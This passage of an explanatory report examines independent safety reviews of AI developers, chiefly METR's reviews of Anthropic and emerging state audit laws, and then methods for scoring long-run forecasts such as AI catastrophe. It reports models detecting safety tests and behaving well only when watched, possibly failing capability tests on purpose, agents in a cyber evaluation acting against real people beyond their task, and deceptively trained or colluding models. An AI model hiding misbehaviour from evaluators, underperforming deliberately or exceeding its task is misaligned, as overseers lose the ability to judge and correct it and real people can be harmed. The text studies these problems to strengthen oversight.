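*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a separate METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions, but it says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, since details of how to speed up AI research could worsen the danger under review. METR reduced the effect of the cuts by listing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss,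 so readers at least know where the gaps are.

Safety reviews can be published without heavy redaction. METR could say of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. When a company withholds most of the evidence, readers have to trust the reviewer, so the reviewer's independence matters much more.

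### How independent is METR?

METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September under an agreement that METR (2026) describes as unpaid, so Anthropic had no fee to withhold. METR still needs funding from other sources, and it appealed for some in a progress report (METR, 2025). It also needs access, which only the developer can grant. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own.

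The terms changed considerably over the next two months:

| Published | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026, Mythos 5.1 | Mainly information from Anthropic, plus brief testing | Could review and edit; METR approved the final version |
| October 2026, misalignment | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| November 2026, automated research | The internal report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |

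On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that six people received company hardware, workspace and nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company cannot veto their risk analyses. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

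Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team may not be operationally independent, because it works on Anthropic's equipment and would lose most of its evidence if the company withdrew access.

Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR probably would too under that standard.

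Gyges is right that evaluators lack authority. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank supervisor represents a government agency that can impose penalties. METR twice found the February report's argument inadequate, and the consequences for Anthropic were bad publicity and some rewriting.

The charge that METR isn't independent is harder to judge. It has published blunt criticism of Anthropic, which a captured reviewer would probably have avoided. But it has agreed with the company's overall conclusion each time, from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) to the two reviews in autumn 2026. An honest reviewer would have this record if the risk really had been low, but so would a reviewer who was comfortable criticizing methods and reluctant to call a friend's product dangerous. Outsiders could tell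 which kind of reviewer METR is only by seeing how it handled a case in which the risk was high.

### Models that recognize tests

Even a fully independent reviewer can be misled if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organization, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and may then give the answers that evaluators expect.

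Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of risky situations, but always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96% of the tests, evaluators will see it misbehave in only 0.4% of them. In 500 tests, they would see about two failures instead of 50, and might reasonably conclude that the model was safe.

In the worst case, a model behaves well only when it suspects a test. But a model that considers the possibility of a test may decide that the situation is real, or may behave well either way. It might also suspect a test just as often in ordinary use, in which case its good behavior would carry over. The danger comes from the difference between how often it is suspicious in tests and in real work, so evaluators need to measure both.

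In Anthropic's August report, this mostly affects m, the chance that a model would try to cause harm. The evidence that its models have no hidden, pervasive misalignment comes partly from an assessment of their behavior, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes. Evidence about capabilities is less vulnerable, because a model can't pass a hard test by pretending. But it could fail one on purpose, so METR's reliance on limited capabilities isn't completely safe either.

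Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for example by giving the model believable data and tools, and can also monitor models in real use. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal work, and uses other AI agents to search for misbehavior. But such monitoring often depends on reading the text in which a model plans its actions. In May, UK AISI warned in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that oversight could degrade as models improve. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

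Realistic tests can also be dangerous. During one of UK AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which their task didn't call for. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work in the autumn. Those precautions were necessary, but a model with restricted internet access may more easily guess that it is being tested.

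### What state law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some of these practices. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains their risk thresholds, safeguards, use of outside evaluators and how they decide whether to release a model. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

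The law leaves the safety judgment to the developer, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. So a company that honestly underestimates a risk is in a much better position than one that hides test results. A developer may remove trade secrets and security information from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

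New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue above $500 million, so publicity may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

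Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require such audits, so neither California nor New York does.

The developer must get audited, so it will presumably choose and pay the auditor, as public companies do with their accountants. Suppose three qualified firms would approve the same weak safety case with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%. If someone assigned one at random, the case would pass half the time. A developer that knew their reputations could pick the most lenient firm and pass 80% of the time, without bribing or pressuring anyone.

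The scope of an audit matters as much as who performs it. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework could approve a company with very loose thresholds. In its reviews, METR asked the harder question of whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

### Licensed auditors, voluntary review and government testing

A licensing system would let a regulator set rules on shareholdings, personal relationships and future employment, and withdraw the license of anyone who broke them. Evaluators would then have more than their reputation to lose by being too lenient, which is all METR currently risks. The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 wouldn't have required evaluators to hold a license, and would have let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked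 AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Mowshowitz doubted that the bill was better than passing nothing, because it would also have overridden many state laws.

One reasonable argument against licensing is that few people can judge a frontier developer's safety evidence, and many of them have worked at these companies or have friends there. A strict version of the accountants' rule might exclude most of METR and leave the work to firms that are independent but don't know what to look for. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Licensing rules could also lock in test methods that models soon learn to recognize.

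Voluntary review avoids these delays. Anthropic gave METR deep access within about a month of promising it, and is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But a company with something to hide can choose a more lenient reviewer, offer less access or end the arrangement, so voluntary review is less reliable for the developers that most need it.

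A government tester doesn't need a developer's fees or a donor's approval, and it can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. But UK AISI isn't a judge the way a court or bank regulator is. In an announcement, the UK government said the institute's first trends report was meant to inform decisions, not recommend policy. Governments also have their own interests, including attracting AI investment. In the same announcement, the UK government praised "huge strides" in safeguards but acknowledged that testers could get past the protections of every system they had tried.

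It would probably be best if developers did not choose their own auditors. A regulator could assign auditors from a licensed pool and pay them from a levy on all large developers. Auditors could hire advisers with industry ties, provided the advisers disclosed those ties and took no part in the verdict. The developer could ask for sensitive details to be removed, but the regulator would see the full version and make the decision. Auditors should also rule separately on whether the risk is low and whether the developer has shown that it is. If they found that the risk was low but the developer had not shown it, as METR did in 2026, the developer could keep its current model in use but would have to fix its argument before releasing a more capable one.

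## Scoring forecasts when no one can check the outcome in time

An auditor can test a model that already exists. But if someone forecasts a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, most people who want to know whether the forecast was good will die before the question closes. Several methods avoid the wait by paying forecasters according to how their answers compare with other people's, so nobody has to rule on the outcome.

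### Where ordinary scoring fails

A payout that is decades away is worth very little today. An investor who can earn 5% a year elsewhere should pay less than three cents now for a contract that is certain to pay a dollar at the end of 2100. The price of a contract that pays only if some event happens by then would therefore be a poor guide to how likely the event is.

Human extinction creates a different problem, because no one would be left to collect payment for predicting it. Suppose a forecaster believes that AI has a 12% chance of causing human extinction, and a platform pays more for lower Brier scores. The forecaster gets paid only if humanity survives, in which case an honest forecast of 12% scores 0.0144 and a dishonest forecast of 0% scores a perfect 0. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives a more ordinary example, in which an employee whose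 pay depends on the company's survival has an incentive to say that it won't go bankrupt.

Counterfactual questions never get an answer. If a government orders a pause in AI training, nobody can observe what would have happened without one. A market could take bets on the number of serious accidents with and without a pause, then refund the bets on whichever condition didn't occur. But *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why comparing the two prices would be misleading, using the example of mask mandates. Governments are most likely to impose a mandate when an epidemic is severe, so forecasters may expect more deaths with one even if they think masks save lives. Similarly, a pause might look harmful because governments would order one only after something had gone badly wrong.

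When checking an answer is expensive but possible, random checks are a simpler solution. Lehmann notes that ordinary scoring still rewards honesty when there is only some chance of a check. An organizer who can afford to investigate one safety claim in ten could pick it at random after the forecasts are in and multiply the prize by ten. The methods below are for questions where even random checks won't work.

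### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed paying people according to how well their answers predict someone else's. Suppose two reviewers are judging a proposal for AI safety research. Half of such proposals are good, and each reviewer likes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. There is then a 68% chance that the second reviewer will like the proposal if the first does, and a 32% chance if the first doesn't. The system uses these probabilities to turn each reviewer's report into a forecast of the other's, then scores the forecast against what the other reviewer reports.

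If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer who likes the proposal can expect a Brier score of about 0.22 for saying so and a worse one, about 0.35, for lying. But if both reviewers praise every proposal without reading it, each scores 0.10, which is much better than either could expect from honest work. This is the main objection to every method in this section, because scoring without checking the outcome can reward people for agreeing even when their reports contain no information.

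The system also has to know how common good proposals are and how reviewers form their opinions. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which gets this information from the respondents. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Prelec's method then rewards answers that are more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = log(actual share / predicted share)

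Suppose a survey asks AI researchers whether they would support a pause, and the results are as follows.

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 20% | 0.41 |
| No | 70% | 79% | −0.12 |

The predicted shares don't add up to 100% because the method uses a geometric average. Yes wins even though most people said No, so joining the majority isn't the best strategy. Respondents also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

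People have a reason to answer honestly because they tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose supporters of a pause expect 30% of people to support it, while opponents expect 17%. A supporter will expect the average prediction to fall between those figures, and so expects Yes to be more common than predicted. An opponent expects 83% of people to say No and the average prediction of No to be lower. Each therefore expects an honest answer to score best, provided that the others are honest and everyone started from the same background beliefs.

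These methods have had mixed results with real people. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played many rounds of a simple peer-prediction game that paid them for agreement. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, and were less truthful than workers who received a flat fee. However, the game made coordination unusually easy, and the flat fee had an advantage because telling the truth took no effort.

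The truth serum appears to have done better, but most of its tests didn't measure whether the scoring itself works. In one, people imagining a donation said they would give 77% of their earnings, while people who had to pay gave 44%. When researchers told people imagining the donation that a scoring system rewarded honesty, the figure fell to 47%. The respondents didn't know how the system worked, so the result shows that people are more honest when they believe someone can detect lies. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method". It would probably work less well on professional forecasters, who would read the formula.

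### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues proposed dividing skilled forecasters into separate teams and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to look for the truth, their best strategy is to look for it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people can settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

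Karger and colleagues tested the idea on questions whose outcomes could be checked. In June 2021 they asked people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained in three randomly assigned groups. One group competed for $100 prizes based on accuracy. Another competed for the same prizes based on how closely their forecasts matched those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The third could win $100 only by lottery. The table shows each group's median error on a standardized scale, where lower is better.

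| Group | Best estimate only | Full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

People rewarded for matching the panel gave best estimates as accurate as those of people paid for accuracy. The panel-matching group did slightly but significantly worse when the measure included how uncertain people said they were. Both groups clearly beat the lottery group.

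Lehmann points out that this differed somewhat from the method Karger and colleagues had proposed. The participants were ordinary people trying to match a panel of known experts, so many probably assumed that the panel was close to the truth. The panel was also competing for accuracy prizes. Two equally skilled teams predicting each other would have less reason to trust each other's forecasts, and experienced forecasters might be better at gaming the scoring.

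In a second study, two teams, each with about a dozen strong forecasters, estimated in August 2020 how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams didn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Nobody can check most of those estimates, but the teams also forecast total deaths for 2020. Their combined median was 280,000, and the actual number was about 379,000. So agreement between the teams didn't guarantee accuracy, although an ordinary scoring rule might not have prevented this mistake either.

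Afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, with an average difference of 15%. One reason to do so is that using private information, such as an obscure article the other team is unlikely to see, could lower a forecaster's score. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams solve this. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%, and team members can share what they find. But if the information is known only inside an AI company and each outsider has a 0.1% chance of learning it, the other team will miss it 95% of the time, so an employee with the best evidence would earn more by ignoring it.

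### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest use of reciprocal scoring on questions about AI was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and subject experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They had incentives both to forecast well and to write arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate. The organizers used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions.

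The two groups remained far apart. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the median forecasts for all causes combined. Experts put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while superforecasters put them at 9% and 1%. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain. The relative gap between the groups was wider for risks from AI.

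| Median forecast for AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was almost six times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction was about eight times as high. The two groups still disagreed after months of discussion, under a scoring system based on other people's forecasts. This is reassuring in one respect, because forecasters who only wanted to match one another could have agreed on a number.

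But reciprocal scoring can't show which group was right. An expert who believes the chance of catastrophe is 12% should answer about 2% when asked to predict the superforecasters' median, and a superforecaster asked to predict the experts' median should answer about 12%. Both could win the full prize without changing their minds about AI. In the 2021 experiment, participants could reasonably treat superforecasters as the better judges of oil prices. For AI risk, people disagree about who the better judges are, so whoever chooses the reference group largely determines which answer gets rewarded.

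### Self-resolving markets

A prediction market adds the forecasts together as it goes, which separate teams don't. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that pays traders without ever learning the outcome. It works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own probability.
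2. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of stopping.
3. When it stops, the last forecast becomes the reference.
4. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else is paid for how much they moved the market toward the reference.

If the market stood at probability p before a forecaster changed it to q, and the reference is r, the payment is:

payment = r × log(q / p) + (1 − r) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

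Suppose a forecaster raises the probability from 20% to 40%. The forecaster earns 0.30 if the market's final forecast is 60%, and loses 0.19 if it is 10%. Srinivasan and colleagues show that traders could also buy and sell contracts in the usual way, except that a Yes contract would pay 60 cents if the final forecast was 60%.

The last forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts and has some extra information, so their answer should be a reasonable substitute for the truth. The flat fee is necessary because someone near the end could gain by misleading the next person. In one example, a forecaster believes the probability is 49%, and the next person has almost no information of their own. The forecaster can report 99% and persuade the next person to say about 99% as well, which helps because two matching, confident forecasts score much better than two uncertain ones. Lying no longer helps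 once enough people with independent information come between the forecaster and the last person.

An organizer who wants to pay an average of 90 forecasters by the formula and 10 the flat fee would set a 1% chance of stopping after each forecast. Because the stopping point is random, no one can know in advance whose forecast will decide the payments.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, which means that nobody can gain by lying alone if everyone else is honest. The proof makes several assumptions about the forecasters:

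- They are rational, care only about their average winnings, and know this about one another.
- They start from the same beliefs and differ only in the information they have received since.
- Different information always leads to a different forecast, so later forecasters can work out what earlier ones knew.
- Once the true answer is fixed, one person's information says nothing further about another's.
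- Everyone's information is worth something, but nobody's is decisive.

All but the last of these assumptions are standard in the theory of ordinary prediction markets. They are less worrying there, because a trader who ignores everyone else and turns out to be right still gets paid. The assumption that forecasters share starting beliefs fits AI risk especially badly. A superforecaster and an AI expert can read the same evidence and still disagree sixfold, so neither can treat the other's forecast as a simple report of new facts. Forecasters on AI also lack independent information, because they read many of the same papers and follow the same people.

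### Agreeing on a wrong answer

A group can agree on a worthless answer either because its members didn't bother to investigate or because they investigated honestly and made the same mistake.

Srinivasan and colleagues' market gives traders a good reason not to simply repeat the current forecast. If everyone repeats it, nobody moves the market and nobody gets paid, except possibly the first forecaster. Repeating the forecast is still an equilibrium, but it pays less than honesty, whereas the two reviewers who praised everything earned at least as much as they would have by being honest. The market pays traders based on how their forecasts compare with the last one. If it instead used the forecast a fixed even number of places later, traders could alternate between 0% and 100% and in theory earn unlimited amounts.

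Karger and colleagues rely more on choosing the right people. They imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. The forecasters could win by all saying zero, all repeating a figure from a quick search, or all doing serious research. If everyone knows that one of them always does the research, the other two have to do it too to match that person's answer. This works if careful researchers reach roughly the same answer, which they didn't do on AI. Keeping the teams anonymous and reading their written reasons would also make it harder for friends on opposite teams to agree on a number in advance.

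None of this protects against an honest mistake. Suppose a market on AI risk stands at 20%, and an analyst with excellent evidence raises it to 60%. Later forecasters don't understand the evidence and bring the market down to 10%, where it stops. The analyst loses 0.51. If the market had paid on the true outcome and the event had happened, the analyst would have gained 1.10. An analyst who foresees this will leave the price alone, so the market can lose its best information without anyone lying. A rich trader who wants AI to look safe could exploit the same weakness by repeatedly pushing the price down. In an ordinary market, others could profit from correcting the price, but here they would profit only if the correction lasted.

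The spread of AI forecasting tools makes shared mistakes more likely, since copies of the same model tend to make the same errors. Two teams that depend on the same model could predict each other's forecasts very well, and so earn high reciprocal scores, even when both are wrong about the outcome.

#### What recent experiments add

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms of this kind and concluded that the evidence for them was too weak to recommend using them yet. In one of the more encouraging results, a 2025 experiment on unlikely events, Atanasov and colleagues found that scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts improved accuracy over no incentive by about as much as the Brier score did. Unlikely events are the right kind to test because many forecasts of AI catastrophe are also in the low single digits of percent.

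Srinivasan and colleagues said the most important next step was to test their market design in experiments. *Self-resolving information markets* reports a laboratory experiment on the broader idea, in which people traded much the same way whether or not the market would pay on the true outcome. This suggests that traders may just answer the question as asked. But people in a laboratory have less money at stake and less time to learn how to manipulate the price than traders on a real platform would.

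Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tried peer prediction on language models. They scored a model's answer by how much it helped a second, often much smaller model predict what other models would say. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge worked less well.

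Peer prediction's advantage over ordinary judges grew when the models being tested were much larger than the one evaluating them. When deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge was worse than guessing at identifying honesty, while peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times its size. That could help evaluators assess models more capable than any judge they trust. But the questions came mostly from school subjects and professional exams, where honest models have good reason to agree. The theory covers a model that lies alone but not models that collude, which copies of the same model might do without communicating.

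*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes letting traders submit evidence as well as forecasts, with a language model judging the result from what they submit. This could help the analyst in the earlier example, who could show the evidence instead of only moving the price. But the method again relies on a judge, and traders could plant evidence. Because traders help create the record that decides their payout, the result they should expect depends partly on what they submit.

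### Short-term indicator questions

The simpler alternative is to ask about something that will happen soon and bears on the distant question. Forecasters who disagree about catastrophe by 2100 can predict benchmark scores, accidents or new laws over the next two years, and an ordinary resolver can rule on those. The tournament included such questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 that have resolved. Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI achieved on three tests.

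| Test | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

A reader who had trusted the groups equally should now trust the experts more on AI progress. Based on MMLU alone, the experts would get about 78% of the reader's trust, since 25 / (25 + 7.2) is 0.78. Multiplying the evidence from all three tests would raise this to about 95%, but that would count much the same surprise three times, because the same improvements in language models raised all three scores.

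It is much less clear what these results imply about catastrophe. The experts may have been right that AI would improve quickly and still be wrong that it will kill many people. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) describes good proxies for long-run outcomes as "elusive" and recommends using reciprocal scores alongside ordinary ones.

Suppose two forecasters each give a 30% chance that an AI agent will cause more than $1 billion of damage by 2030. One thinks the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 20% if this happens and 5% if it doesn't, for an overall estimate of 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5%, or 9.5%. The other thinks the two chances are 1% and 0.1%, for an overall estimate of about 0.4%. They will get identical scores on the 2030 indicator, whatever happens, even though their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by a factor of about 25.

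Organizers can reduce this problem by asking for the conditional estimates before the indicator resolves. If the damage occurs, the first forecaster has already committed to 20%, and anyone can check whether they adopt that estimate. The two sides should also choose the indicators together, because benchmark questions will favor people who expect rapid progress, while questions about deaths or economic disruption may favor those who expect little to change. The most useful questions are ones on which the sides give very different probabilities and both say beforehand that the answer would change their minds. Reciprocal scoring can then give forecasters an incentive on the estimates that no short-term event will test, preferably with reference groups drawn from both sides and results published separately for each.
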